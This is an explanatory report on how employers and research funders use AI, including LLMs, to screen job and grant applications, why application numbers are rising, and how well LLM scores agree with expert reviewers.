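# AI Screening of Job and Grant Applications and the Role of Human Decision-Makers

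## The stages of selection and the tools used at each

AI screening is the use of software to make, or help make, the first judgement on a job or grant application, which determines whether it is considered further. Employers have used recruitment software for more than 20 years. Early systems searched CVs for words, and later ones learned from records of whom recruiters had contacted or hired. Since about 2023, employers have also used large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text. LLMs can read an application and produce a score, a ranking or a written assessment. Research funders and charitable foundations have been more cautious. People who use these tools mostly describe them as aids and insist that a person decides, but whether that is true depends a good deal on the stage at which the tool is used.

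### From submission to decision

*The application explosion* (Tyler, 2026) reports an average of 140 applications per graduate vacancy in the United Kingdom. Before applications for such a job arrive, the hiring manager, who will usually supervise the new employee, agrees with a recruiter what the job requires. The recruiter, or a question in the online form, removes people who lack a legal right to work or a compulsory qualification. The recruiter then reads the remaining applications against the criteria, ranks the better ones and agrees a shortlist with the manager, who interviews the shortlisted candidates and chooses one. The other applicants get a message, usually a standard one, and rarely have a formal route of appeal.

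Research grants go through similar stages, but different people run them. The funder's staff write the call and check eligibility, outside experts score the proposals, and a panel of researchers discusses the highest-scoring ones before the funder approves the awards. Unsuccessful applicants often receive the experts' comments. Where they can appeal, they can normally challenge a fault in the procedure but not the scientific judgement. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity in southern Europe, receives more than 600 proposals for its biomedical research call and funds 25 to 33, according to *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook on AI for research funders.

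The first and last numbers in the table below are based on those two cases. The numbers in between are invented to illustrate the general pattern.

| Stage | Who normally decides (job) | Left | Who normally decides (grant) | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | Hiring manager, with a recruiter | 140 | Funder's board and staff | 600 |
| Eligibility check | Recruiter or online form | 120 | Funder's staff | 570 |
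| Screening | Recruiter | 30 | Funder's staff, or one or two experts | 480 |
| Ranking and shortlist | Recruiter and hiring manager | 8 | Outside experts, through their scores | 80 |
| Interview or panel | Hiring manager and colleagues | 3 | Panel of researchers | 35 |
| Final decision | Hiring manager | 1 | Funder's board | 30 |

If a manager interviews eight out of 140 applicants, 132 have been turned away before the manager speaks to anyone. Some other posts attract fewer applications per place. The Institute of Student Employers (ISE) counted more than 1.7 million applications for 31,577 hires and work placements in its *Student Recruitment Survey 2026*, about 54 for each place. Employers still turn away most applicants at the stage where each application gets the least attention, which is also where a tool saves the most labour.

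### Mistakes that show and mistakes that do not

A false rejection turns away an applicant whom a full and competent assessment would have advanced, and a false advance passes on one it would have turned away. These errors differ in how much harm they do and how easily anyone discovers them.

Suppose a hospital receives 500 applications for a data analyst post, and competent people with unlimited time would advance 50 of them. The hospital's screening advances 100: 40 of the good ones and 60 others. Interviewers will meet the 60 and notice that they are weaker. The 10 good applicants who were lost are among 400 rejected files that nobody has a reason to reopen, and the hospital would have to read an average of 40 of those files carefully to find one of them. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, because outcomes exist only for the people the organisation selected. It also biases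 what the organisation learns, since weak interviewees give it a reason to screen more strictly, while it receives no complaint it could act on about the good applicants it rejected.

Later stages cannot recover good applicants lost in screening. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of recruitment AI, treats hiring as a chain in which a system recalls a pool of candidates, filters it, ranks those who remain, and then moves to judgement and action. Errors early in the chain limit every later stage. The hospital's screening kept 40 of 50 good applicants, so even flawless interviewers could identify only 80% of them.

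The "la Caixa" Foundation is unusual in having measured some of its false rejections. Its software flags proposals that look unlikely to win, and two human reviewers read each one. The foundation rejects a flagged proposal without a full evaluation only if both reviewers are fairly sure that it is not good enough. During the pilot, one of the 86 proposals rejected this way still won funding, which *Funding by Algorithm* calls a high level of accuracy. If the pilot had the call's usual success rate of about 5%, 86 proposals picked at random would have included about four winners. One is better than that, but the numbers are small enough that the difference could be luck. The count also leaves out any proposal that deserved a full review but would not have won. In live use, the foundation treats each early rejection as a "win" because it saves the experts' time, and rejected proposals no longer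 reach the people who could show that the rejection was wrong.

### How each kind of tool produces its output

The hospital's advertisement asks for three things: SQL, the standard language for querying databases; three years' experience; and an ability to explain data to people who are not analysts. One (invented) applicant writes:

> I spent four years at a pharmacy chain, where I built the stock database in PostgreSQL and taught branch managers to read the weekly reports. I have been out of work for the past two years to care for my father.

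**Fixed rules and keyword filters** compare the application with a list that somebody wrote. If the hospital's rule requires "SQL" as a separate word, it rejects an applicant who mentions only PostgreSQL, a database system that people query in SQL. Somebody who notices this error can fix the rule in a minute. The same rule would pass an applicant who listed SQL as a skill but had never used it. According to Zhao and Wei, people can inspect such rules, but the rules fail on synonyms, implied skills and CVs with an unexpected layout.

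**Models trained on past decisions** learn from old applications, each with a label such as "advanced" or "not advanced". Training adjusts the model to fit those labels as closely as it can, and the organisation then runs it on new applications. It might give the pharmacy analyst a score of 0.06 and rank her 400th of 500, without giving a reason. The score may be low because few of the people the hospital advanced in earlier years had a two-year gap. It estimates how likely the hospital's past recruiters would have been to advance her, not how well she would do the job. Some recruitment platforms instead train their models on clicks, messages and applications. Zhao and Wei point out that a missing application in such data may mean only that the person never saw the advertisement.

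The "la Caixa" system is one of these. The foundation trains its models on the scientific text of proposals from earlier years and the scores experts gave them, leaving out personal data and the team's research record. Three algorithms then estimate the probability that a new proposal will fail. *Funding by Algorithm* warns that models trained on a funder's past portfolio will probably work poorly on radically new ideas, and the one proposal that the pilot wrongly rejected was uncommon.

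**LLMs given a rubric** receive the criteria, a scoring scale and the application as text, and generate an assessment. For the same applicant, an LLM might write: "Databases 4/5, built a stock database in PostgreSQL. Experience 5/5, four years. Explaining data 4/5, taught branch managers. Advance. Check whether skills are current." This is far more useful to a recruiter than 0.06. It is also more persuasive, but an LLM can write an equally fluent sentence about something that isn't in the application. Zhao and Wei would have the system mark each criterion as supported, contradicted or unknown and cite the evidence, so that missing information does not count against the applicant unnoticed. An LLM can also give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, which a keyword rule never does. The example here favors the LLM because it uses an application chosen to defeat a keyword search.

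**AI interviewers** gather and assess new evidence. HR Brew's *Overwhelmed by applications, recruiters turn to AI pre-screening tools* describes one that LinkedIn has begun testing with small businesses. The employer enters questions and the answers it hopes to hear, and the software compares each candidate's answers with them. The pharmacy analyst would get a chance to explain what PostgreSQL is. But the assessment can be no better than the answers the employer enters, and a good answer the employer did not think of may score badly.

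Large systems combine several of these methods. Zhao and Wei describe platforms that use little computation to retrieve candidates from a very large pool, then apply hard filters, and run computationally intensive ranking models only on the few who remain. If a simple word search drops an application at the first stage, an LLM used at the last stage never receives it.

### Deciding, recommending and shaping

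AI can make a decision, recommend one to a person, or influence one by determining what the person sees and in what order. Its role depends less on the type of tool than on how the organisation uses it. A keyword filter makes the decision if a hospital lets it send rejections without human review. If a recruiter reads each file the filter marks before anything happens, the filter only makes a recommendation, as the software at the "la Caixa" Foundation does.

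A tool set up only to recommend candidates can end up deciding who advances if recruiters stop checking its output. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters in late 2025. One used an AI system for initial screening and felt no need to double-check whom it filtered out, because she trusted it. Another said she could move the 15% of candidates an AI agent had approved on to interview "almost blindly", and still felt in control because the bot did only what she told it to. The study sought out recruiters who already used generative AI, so it can't show how common this is, but it does show that a recruiter can sincerely report making every decision while checking few of the AI's decisions.

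Shaping is harder to notice. Say the hospital uses its trained model only to sort the list, and forbids it to reject anybody. A recruiter opens the files from the top, finds enough good people in the first 100 and stops. The pharmacy analyst is 400th. When the hospital fills the post, she gets the same message as everyone else. The hospital has in effect rejected her, yet no person judged her application and no record shows a rejection: the software only sorted and the recruiter only stopped reading. The recruiter's available time fixed the cut-off at 100, and the model determined who fell below it. (Whether such an ordering counts as a decision in law is a separate matter.)

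AI can influence selection before anyone applies. A director of recruitment told Surati and colleagues that his team uses Google's Gemini to transcribe the conversation with the hiring manager and then write the interview questions and scoring rubrics from it, leaving little for people to do afterwards. He also said that his company does not use AI for any real hiring decisions. Another recruiter puts AI summaries of interviews into the file for the hiring manager, and people very rarely look at the full transcripts. In both cases a person makes the choice using criteria or evidence that the software has already selected.

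Funders tend to draw a different line, allowing AI in administration but not in scientific judgement. DORA's *Navigating AI in funding* (2026), which describes two meetings between this research-assessment reform group and over 40 representatives of research funders, reports that most funders prohibit AI in scientific triage, while several use it for administrative matching. Matching still affects decisions, because the choice of reviewer can alter a proposal's chances. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a tool that converts the titles and abstracts of proposals, and of possible reviewers' publications, into lists of numbers and pairs the closest ones, while balancing workloads and avoiding conflicts of interest. Staff check the result. *Funding by Algorithm* reports that, in tests, agreement with human choices of reviewer reached 92% in the life sciences but only 68% in the social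 sciences and humanities, where less of the published work appears in the databases.

### How many organisations use them

In December 2025, SHRM, the American professional body for human resources, surveyed its research panel for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of the respondents, 39% said their human resources function used AI, and 27% said it used AI in recruiting. At most 27% therefore used it for screening, since recruiting also includes tasks such as scheduling interviews and placing advertisements. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in human resources, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Because large employers each handle many applications, the share of applicants screened by AI is probably higher than the share of employers that screen with it. SHRM did not weight its sample to represent employers at large.

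Vendors of CV-writing software report higher figures. Resume Genius polled 1,000 American hiring managers for a 2026 report, Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, and found that 79% use AI somewhere in hiring and 35% use it to screen or rank applications. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* found that 73% of 1,000 American hiring managers use AI in hiring decisions. Both companies gain when jobseekers worry about machines reading their CVs. Still, the 35% is not very far from SHRM's 27%, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from what a survey counts as "use".

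British and Irish-based research suggests much lower use. Ulster University found in September 2025 that only 4% of the employers it surveyed had adopted AI in recruitment. *Students use AI to compete, yet oppose AI assessment* (Rea, 2026) cites ISE's employer data and describes the use of AI in hiring as "currently minimal". But 95% of the students and graduates surveyed by Rea's organisation believed that employers use AI to shortlist candidates.

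Very few charitable funders say they use generative AI to assess applicants. In 2025 Candid, an American organisation that collects data on non-profits, asked 529 foundations whether they used it to screen applicants or help decide whom to fund. Mika (2025), in *Will AI soon be reviewing your grant applications?*, reports that 1% said yes and 97% said no, while 3% expected to do so in the next few years and 19% answered "maybe". The question did not cover older kinds of trained model. There is no comparable count for research funders, but DORA's impression is that most forbid AI in triage, and a few cases of its use are documented. The "la Caixa" system has been live since 2023. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a trial in which, by the funder's own assessment, AI supported funding decisions as well as human reviewers did, at a tenth of the cost.

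## Why rising application numbers push organisations towards automated sorting

Employers and funders who adopt AI screening usually point to volume. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Applications have outgrown the time that staff have to read them.
2. The organisation cannot cut the number that arrive.
3. AI sorts applications well enough.
4. People stay in control of the result.

The conclusion is that the organisation should let AI do the first sort. The first two premises are only about the volume of applications, so an organisation can check them without knowing anything about AI. They matter because a funder that could halve its applications by some acceptable means might never need to determine whether the software is accurate.

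### Applications and reading time

Suppose 300 people apply for a job and a recruiter wants to spend five minutes on each application. That would take 25 hours. If she has only 10 hours, she can read 120 applications and leave 180 unread, or give all 300 two minutes each. At this volume, the alternative to AI screening is a quick skim of every application or no reading at all for most of them, not the careful human reading that people often compare it with.

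Is 300 realistic? Most counts of job applications come from companies that sell recruitment software. Perry's *Recruiter Productivity* (2026) analyses 109 million applications to employers that use the Ashby platform. Greenhouse's *The Hire Standard* (2026) covers 161.8 million applications to American employers. Past the Bots' *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells CV checks to jobseekers, repeats a median from Workday, a third platform. Two other sources come from people with no screening product to sell. The Institute of Student Employers' *5 trends you need to know from ISE's Recruitment Survey 2025* covers graduate jobs at large British employers. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), by the economists Galdin and Silbert, uses internal records from Freelancer.com, where people bid for short remote jobs.

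| Source | What it counts | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry | Average applications per hire | 121 (early 2021) | 291 (early 2026) |
| Greenhouse | Applications per hire | 249 (January 2026) | 199 (August 2026) |
| Past the Bots | Median applicants per filled role | 58 (2025) | 69 (2026) |
| Institute of Student Employers | Average applications per graduate vacancy | 86 (2022/3) | 140 (2024/5) |
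| Galdin and Silbert | Average applications per coding job | 29 (2021–22) | 63 (2022–24) |

Averaging these figures makes little sense. A median of 69 and a mean of 291 could even describe the same labour market, if a minority of vacancies attract thousands of people. Each vendor also has data only on its own customers, and application numbers vary widely by type of customer. In the Greenhouse data, the smallest employers get 474 applications per hire and the largest get 171.

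The number of applications per hire also rises when employers hire fewer people, even if total applications stay the same. The Greenhouse figures show the reverse. Between January and August 2026, applications stayed flat while hires rose 27.7%, so the ratio fell by a fifth although recruiters had just as much to read. Similarly, applications per recruiter rise when recruiting teams shrink. Gem's *The 2026 recruiting benchmarks report is almost here* puts the applications each recruiter handles 93% above the 2021 level, in teams that are 14% smaller. If both figures describe the same employers, total applications rose by about 66%, and the rest of the increase per recruiter came from smaller teams.

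So employers partly choose how much time they spend reading applications. At five minutes each, the 291 applications behind an average hire in Perry's data would take about 24 hours to read. The same employers already spend 23.3 hours interviewing for each technical hire and 12.2 for each business hire. Perry's average recruiter makes 7.3 hires a quarter, which means about 2,100 applications, or 177 hours of reading, about a third of a full-time quarter. That is a heavy workload, but a possible one. Employers who say that nobody can read all the applications often mean that the hours are better spent on other work, and they may well be right.

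Recruiters seem to be keeping up with the rise in applications. Ashby (2026) reports that applications per hire have doubled since 2021 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and that recruiters there are "largely absorbing that load without it becoming unmanageable". The company sells an AI feature for reviewing applications, and recruiters can handle more applications if they don't have to read them. Perry also notes that employers now interview about 4% of applicants, roughly half the share of 2021, and that interviewees are more likely than before to get an offer. He takes this to mean that employers are picking the right people to interview. He may be right, but the offer rate doesn't measure how many good applicants were among the other 96%.

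### The pressure on funders

The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* summarises an analysis by Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon of hundreds of thousands of applications to 12 funders in six countries. Applications rose 17% between 2022 and 2024, and 57% between 2022 and 2025. If the same funders supplied both figures, applications rose 34% in the last year. Applications for postdoctoral fellowships at the British Academy grew 14%, while those for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships grew 142%, so the average does not predict much about any particular scheme. The 12 funders are also not a random sample, because they are partners of the institute, which Wilsdon directs.

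Applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, have risen by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants it funds has halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. If both figures cover the same schemes, a success rate that started at 30% would now be about 8%.

Funders find it harder than employers to get more reading time, because they need experts, who mostly have other jobs. The European Research Council (ERC) relies on 91 panels of researchers, which each meet in Brussels twice a year. Leptin (2026), in *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding*, writes that the system worked when a panel handled 50 to 150 proposals, and that some now have more than 250. The council has added panel members, but a panel stops working as a group beyond a certain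 size. Each session lasts a week. If that includes 40 hours of meetings, a panel could spend 24 minutes on each of 100 proposals, but under 10 minutes on each of 250.

A small charitable fund can face the same problem during in-depth evaluation. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, rejected 611 of its last 1,000 applications at the first desk screening, evaluated the other 389 in depth and approved 30. These figures come from a developer who is promoting an AI tool for grant applicants and has an interest in making the process look wasteful. He gives no timings, but if a desk screening took 10 minutes and an in-depth evaluation took three hours, the fund would have spent 167 hours on screening and 1,167 on evaluation. Faster screening would save very little time unless the fund also let the software reject proposals that now get a full evaluation,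 and those are presumably harder to judge.

### How much of the rise comes from generative AI

Figures for British graduate jobs are a useful check because they long predate ChatGPT. Employers received an average of 38 applications per vacancy in 2002/3. They received 91 in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, according to Bdaily's *Competition for graduate jobs reaches a record high* (2021), partly because that year's graduates were competing with those who had left university during a lockdown the year before. The average then jumped from 86 to 140 in the first full recruitment year after ChatGPT, which looks like an effect of AI. But Tyler's figure in April 2026 was no higher, even though students kept adopting AI after 2024.

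The Institute of Student Employers' *Apprenticeships rise as graduate vacancies drop 8%* gives other explanations. Employers have fewer graduate roles, and LinkedIn's Easy Apply lets students apply in a few clicks without AI. Many employers have also dropped their minimum grades in A-levels, the exams that English pupils take at 18, so people whom the online form would once have turned away now count as applicants.

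In the United States, too, jobs have become harder to find. *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that job openings fell to a five-month low in August 2026 and that monthly hiring is close to its lowest in ten years, excluding the pandemic. People who cannot find work apply for more jobs, whether or not they use a chatbot. The size of the increase is hard to establish. LinkedIn's chief executive says that jobseekers send 30% more applications than before the pandemic. Simplify, an employment platform, told the same magazine that its average rose from 22 applications a month in 2024 to 45 in May 2025. *Job applicants are winning the AI arms race against recruiters*, in Hindustan Times, gives a Greenhouse figure of a 239% rise in applications per candidate since ChatGPT's release. These companies are probably measuring different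 people in different ways, and none of the figures separates the effect of AI from that of the labour market.

The Freelancer.com records come closest to separating the possible causes of rising application numbers. Galdin and Silbert compare the 23 months before ChatGPT's release with the 20 months after it. Employers posted coding jobs at almost the same monthly rate in both periods, so a drop in postings does not explain why applications per job more than doubled. Although the later period was shorter, 46% more people applied, and each sent 23% more applications on average. More of the growth therefore came from additional applicants than from more applications per person. Easier writing may have brought in some of the new applicants, since the share of applications from people who had never won a job on the site rose from 13% to 21%. Others may have come because they had lost work elsewhere.

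SwissCore's *Impact of the use of LLMs in proposal writing* describes a study by the European Commission's research centre, which estimated that about 40% of the abstracts companies submitted to Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, contained some AI-generated text by 2024. Small and less productive firms, often in countries with weaker English, used AI most. One would expect AI to bring in such applicants by making proposals easier to write, although the study did not measure whether they would have applied without it. Tight budgets also matter. UKRI's seven-year period began well before ChatGPT, and when a funder halves its awards, many of the rejected applicants will submit another proposal. Rees and Wilsdon think AI has played a significant part, but Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026) quotes them as saying it is "not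 yet possible to pinpoint exactly whether or how" AI use drove the changes.

How an organisation should respond to rising application numbers depends on the cause. If the cause is a weak labour market, numbers should fall when hiring recovers, and an employer that has rebuilt its process around automated rejection will have made a permanent change to deal with a temporary problem. An increase that comes from applications being easier to write should last, because writing them will not become harder again.

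### What an application reveals when it costs effort

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an employer can learn about someone's ability from an action that is useless in itself, as long as the action is easier for able people than for others. Much of the later research applied this idea to education, but it also applies to cover letters.

Suppose a hospital wants to hire a data analyst. An applicant who has run databases for four years needs 30 minutes to write half a page on what she would do with the hospital's records. An applicant who knows little about the work needs three hours to write anything as good. If a tailored letter improves either person's chances by an amount worth one hour of effort, only the first applicant has reason to write one. The second sends a standard letter, so the hospital can tell them apart. But if an LLM can write a tailored letter for either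 of them in a minute, both send one, and the hospital learns much less from it.

The same fall in cost also makes the pile bigger. It is worth applying when the chance of success multiplied by the value of the job exceeds the cost of applying:

$$p \times V > c$$

If getting a job is worth 200 hours of effort to someone and each application takes two hours, she should apply for any job she has more than a 1% chance of getting. If each application takes six minutes, that threshold falls to 0.05%. The extra applications are for jobs she is unlikely to get, so employers receive more applications, and each is a weaker sign that the applicant is suitable or even interested.

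Galdin and Silbert had an LLM score how closely each proposal addressed the job post, and measured effort by the time between a worker's first opening the post and applying. Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than average improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who tailored their proposals more tended to put in more effort, and those who put in more effort were more likely to finish the job successfully. After LLMs spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the hired worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

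The two economists then used the earlier data to simulate a market in which written proposals carry no information. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers lost almost nothing, since they also paid lower wages. Workers bore most of the losses, especially able ones, who tend to charge more and could no longer show why. The simulation models an extreme case and doesn't measure who got hired after 2022. The median worker in the earlier period also spent only 42 seconds on an application, so the results may not carry over to a cover letter that takes an evening or a grant proposal that takes months. I would expect the loss of information to be larger there, but we can't tell from the Freelancer.com data.

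*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) uses a different method but studies the same website, so it does not show that the effect exists in other markets. In April 2023 Freelancer.com gave workers on certain membership plans a button that writes a tailored cover letter. Afterwards the correlation between tailoring and callbacks, meaning private conversations that employers start with applicants, fell by 52%. Employers turned to workers' reputation scores on the site, which are harder to fake and which newcomers lack. The correlation between these scores and callbacks rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in the number of hires, in wages or in how many jobs workers completed. That is compatible with the simulation, because employers can make the same number of hires but choose different people.

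Grant proposals have also become harder to tell apart. In the data that Rees and Wilsdon analysed, 20% of applications fell below the quality threshold in 2018, but only 5% did in 2025. They suggest assessing researchers more than proposals. This resembles what employers on Freelancer.com did on their own, and it carries the same risk for people at the start of a career.

### How rejection produces more applications

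If each application has a 2% chance of success, a jobseeker who wants a 75% chance of at least one offer needs to send 69. If the chance falls to 1%, she needs to send 138. Doubling her applications is sensible for her, but if everybody does it and the number of jobs stays the same, each application's chance halves again. On Freelancer.com, applications per job rose to 2.2 times their earlier level, and each application's chance of winning fell to 45% of what it had been.

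AI screening by employers can also feed this process. An employer who spends almost no time or money rejecting people has less reason to discourage weak applications, and applicants who think no person will read their letter have less reason to write it themselves. In *'Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters'* (Paoli, 2025), the head of Greenhouse calls the result an "AI doom loop". His company's survey of 1,200 American jobseekers found that nearly half were sending more applications than the year before, and that almost half trusted hiring less. Advertisements for jobs that nobody is trying to fill make matters worse, because every application to one is wasted. Greenhouse puts them at 18–22% of postings, according to *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026).

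Each step is plausible, but the surveys show only that AI screening and applications rose together, not that faster rejection caused people to apply more. Such a loop should also keep accelerating until something stops it, and job applications may already have stopped accelerating. Applications per hire in Perry's data peaked at 319 in late 2024, British graduate applications have levelled off, and Greenhouse's total was flat for most of 2026, although Workday's median is still climbing. Where growth has stopped, perhaps jobseekers ran out of suitable vacancies.

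Grant applications show less sign of levelling off. Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose 'existential threat' to how grants are awarded* (2026) reports that Wilsdon told a webinar that early data for 2026 suggest even faster growth. Munger, in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions*, gives a reason why this growth might continue. When reviewers can no longer tell good proposals from adequate ones, selection starts to look like a lottery, so it makes sense for applicants to submit more proposals.

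### What it costs to cut the inflow

Funders have more control over how many applications they receive than employers do, because they know who is applying and applicants have few other places to go. The simplest measure is a cap. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has accepted no more than six applications a year from any one principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project. NIH (2025) explained that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. The cap prevents this but cannot do much about general growth, since NIH expects it to affect relatively few people. It burdens investigators who run many projects and anyone who needs to revise and resubmit, because resubmissions count towards the six.

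Freelancer.com's cap on bids has the same limitation, since it restricts how often each person applies but not how many people apply. The site allows free members six bids a month and sells larger allowances, up to 100 bids for $8.95, yet the average job in Cui and colleagues' sample attracted 51 bids.

**Bans on reapplying** go further. The ERC already made applicants with low first-stage scores sit out one or two years, and on 16 April 2026 it announced that it would lengthen each ban by a year. Leptin wrote that appeals to researchers to think carefully before applying had not done enough. A decent argument for such a ban, in Spence's terms, is that a fee or a longer form burdens all applicants equally, whereas a ban is a greater risk for those who expect a low score, so they should be the first to stay away. This works only if applicants can predict their scores and the scores reflect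 the quality of their applications; where scores depend on luck, the ban penalises applicants for being unlucky.

More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter against the change. They argued that it would discourage bold ideas and hurt young researchers and those in countries with weaker funding, as The Transmitter's *European Research Council backtracks on stricter grant resubmission rules* reports. The change also applied to people who had submitted in 2024 and 2025 without knowing that a low score would make them wait an extra year. On 29 April the European Research Council (ERC) withdrew the longer bans for its main individual grants. According to its *ERC Scientific Council readjusts rules for reapplication* (2026), researchers graded C at the first stage in 2025 or 2026, or B in 2026, still cannot apply in 2027. For Synergy grants, which fund teams, a low score in the ERC's individual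 competitions now counts as well. The rules for 2028 are undecided.

The signatories also wanted another €500 million a year for the ERC, which would increase its budget of €2.3–2.7 billion by about 20%. Science|Business' *European Research Council reversal follows a backlash against new measures* reports that applications to many ERC calls are growing by more than 30% a year. At that pace, success rates would be back where they started within a year, and the panels would have no fewer proposals to read.

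Their main alternative was a short first-stage proposal, followed by a full one from applicants who pass that stage. A panel that spends an hour on each of 250 full proposals needs 250 hours. If it instead reads 250 outlines at 15 minutes each and then 50 full proposals, it needs about 113 hours. Applicants save even more time. But a short outline is quick to write, especially with an LLM, and if the call attracts 800 of them, the panel saves no time. Reviewers would also reject most applicants on less evidence.

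**Partial lotteries** choose at random among proposals that have passed a quality threshold. The Swiss National Science Foundation has tried this after an initial screening, as SwissCore notes, and the British Academy has used it for small research grants. Panels no longer have to argue over proposals they cannot really tell apart, and applicants gain nothing by polishing a proposal beyond the threshold. But somebody still has to read every application against that threshold, and if 95% of them pass, the selection is almost entirely random. This hurts the applicants with the best ideas, because their chances are no better than anyone else's. Without a cap on entries, everyone also has a reason to apply as often as possible.

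Some of these measures only shift the work to others. Rees complains that funders' short-term fixes often leave universities to decide whose proposals go forward.

Employers have fewer options for limiting applications. OpenAI allows each candidate five applications in six months, according to Hindustan Times. Such a limit helps a company with hundreds of attractive vacancies, but not a firm with one vacancy and 300 applicants who have each applied there once and to 40 other firms. Limiting each candidate's total applications across employers would require the cooperation of job platforms, which have little reason to make applying harder.

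An employer can instead ask for an early work sample, such as a short piece of analysis. If 300 people each spend an hour on one, they do 300 hours of unpaid work to spare the recruiter 25 hours of reading. If half of them drop out, she still has 150 samples to mark, which takes 25 hours at 10 minutes each. She gets better evidence, provided the applicants did the work themselves, but she saves no time unless software does the marking, which is also automated sorting. Some capable, interested applicants will drop out because they already have a job, or have children or a parent to care for. Robert Newry, whose company sells psychometric tests, suggests tasks that applicants cannot paste into a chatbot, such as visual puzzles, but applicants can easily photograph a puzzle and give the chatbot the image.

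Finally, an employer can advertise less. The Institute of Student Employers' *ISE response to Adzuna graduate vacancy figures* suggests that some may already do so because they receive so many applications, or may approach people directly on LinkedIn instead. This costs little and reduces the number of applications, but it excludes people who would have applied if they had known about the job.

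## How accurately AI sorts applications

Where there are still more applications than people have time to read, the case for AI screening depends on its third premise, that AI sorts applications well enough. Public tests of LLMs on this task are recent, and several measure only how closely the software agrees with people who often disagree with each other.

### What "accurate" could mean

Validity is the degree to which a score measures or predicts what the organisation wants to know about the applicant. A hospital that is hiring a data analyst could test the validity of its screening software in three ways:

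1. Compare the scores with those its recruiters gave the same applications.
2. Wait a year and see whether the people with high scores turned out to be good analysts.
3. Check whether the software applies the advertised criteria, so that a CV that shows SQL scores higher than the same CV without it.

Screening software can do well on one measure of accuracy and badly on another. Software that perfectly copies a careless recruiter will match the recruiter's decisions but misapply the criteria. Software can also apply the criteria faithfully and still choose poorly if the criteria have little to do with the job.

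The hospital cares most about later performance, but it has the least data on it because it sees how people perform only if it hired them. This problem is called selective labels. Suppose the hospital's recruiters have always turned away applicants with a two-year gap in their employment. Twenty such people apply each year, and five of them would have made good analysts. A model trained on the recruiters' decisions will reject all 20. If the hospital then tests the model on a year of decisions that it kept out of the training data, the model will agree with the recruiters on all 20, and the test will count the five false rejections as correct. Training on ten more years of decisions would not help, since they all contain the same mistake.

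Data on performance can mislead too. If the recruiters once made an exception for two outstanding people with gaps, both presumably did well, and a model trained on performance could treat a gap as a good sign. A useful score can also look useless if the hospital hires only people with high scores, because its employees' scores then differ so little that they barely correlate with performance, even if the people it rejected would have done much worse. The hospital could get better data by advancing a few low-scoring applicants at random, but it would have to interview people it expects to turn down.

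Funders have the further difficulty that a good proposal can fail through bad luck. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, give the example of a vaccine that researchers have to abandon because of unexpected side effects. Marking the proposal down for that would be unfair. British funders therefore treat the average opinion of several experts, moderated by a panel, as the closest thing to a right answer, and most tests of LLMs on grant proposals use the same standard.

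### How far LLMs agree with expert reviewers

Thelwall and colleagues used six open-weight LLMs, which an organisation can download and run on its own computers, to assess 2,267 proposals. The proposals came from 2023 calls by UKRI's councils for economic and social research and for engineering and physical sciences. The best of the six models, Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored each proposal ten times with slightly different instructions, and the researchers averaged the ten scores.

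These scores were not useful as marks out of six. In one of the calls, reviewers gave an average of 4.37 and Gemma gave 4.70, and Gemma's marks varied only about a third as much. A funder that rejected everything Gemma marked below 4 would have rejected almost nothing. The researchers therefore compared the order of the applications instead, using rank correlation, which measures how closely two scorers' rankings agree on a scale from -1 to 1. Identical rankings have a correlation of 1, and unrelated ones about 0.

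| Experts | Gemma with the experts' average | Gemma with one expert | One expert with another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Panellists | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Gemma agreed with a single reviewer somewhat less (0.19) than two reviewers agreed with each other (0.24). Its agreement with the reviewers' average was higher (0.26) because an average is easier to agree with than an individual, as the reviewers' quirks partly cancel out. Given two proposals, Gemma would pick the one that reviewers preferred 57–61% of the time, depending on the call, compared with 50% by chance.

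Gemma looks much worse when compared with the panellists, but some of that gap comes from how the panel scores were produced. Panellists read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which pulls their scores together, so the 0.38 figure does not measure independent agreement. They also scored only the proposals that had passed the reviewers' stage. This is another case of selective labels, because the weakest proposals, which ought to be the easiest to rank, had already been removed.

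The test also put the models at a disadvantage. They received only two sections of each proposal, on what the project would achieve and how, although the instructions also covered the team, the budget and ethics. UKRI kept the proposals in a secure environment without internet access, which ruled out the large commercial LLMs, so all six models were small or mid-sized. A stronger model with the whole application would probably do better than 0.26, but the study does not show by how much.

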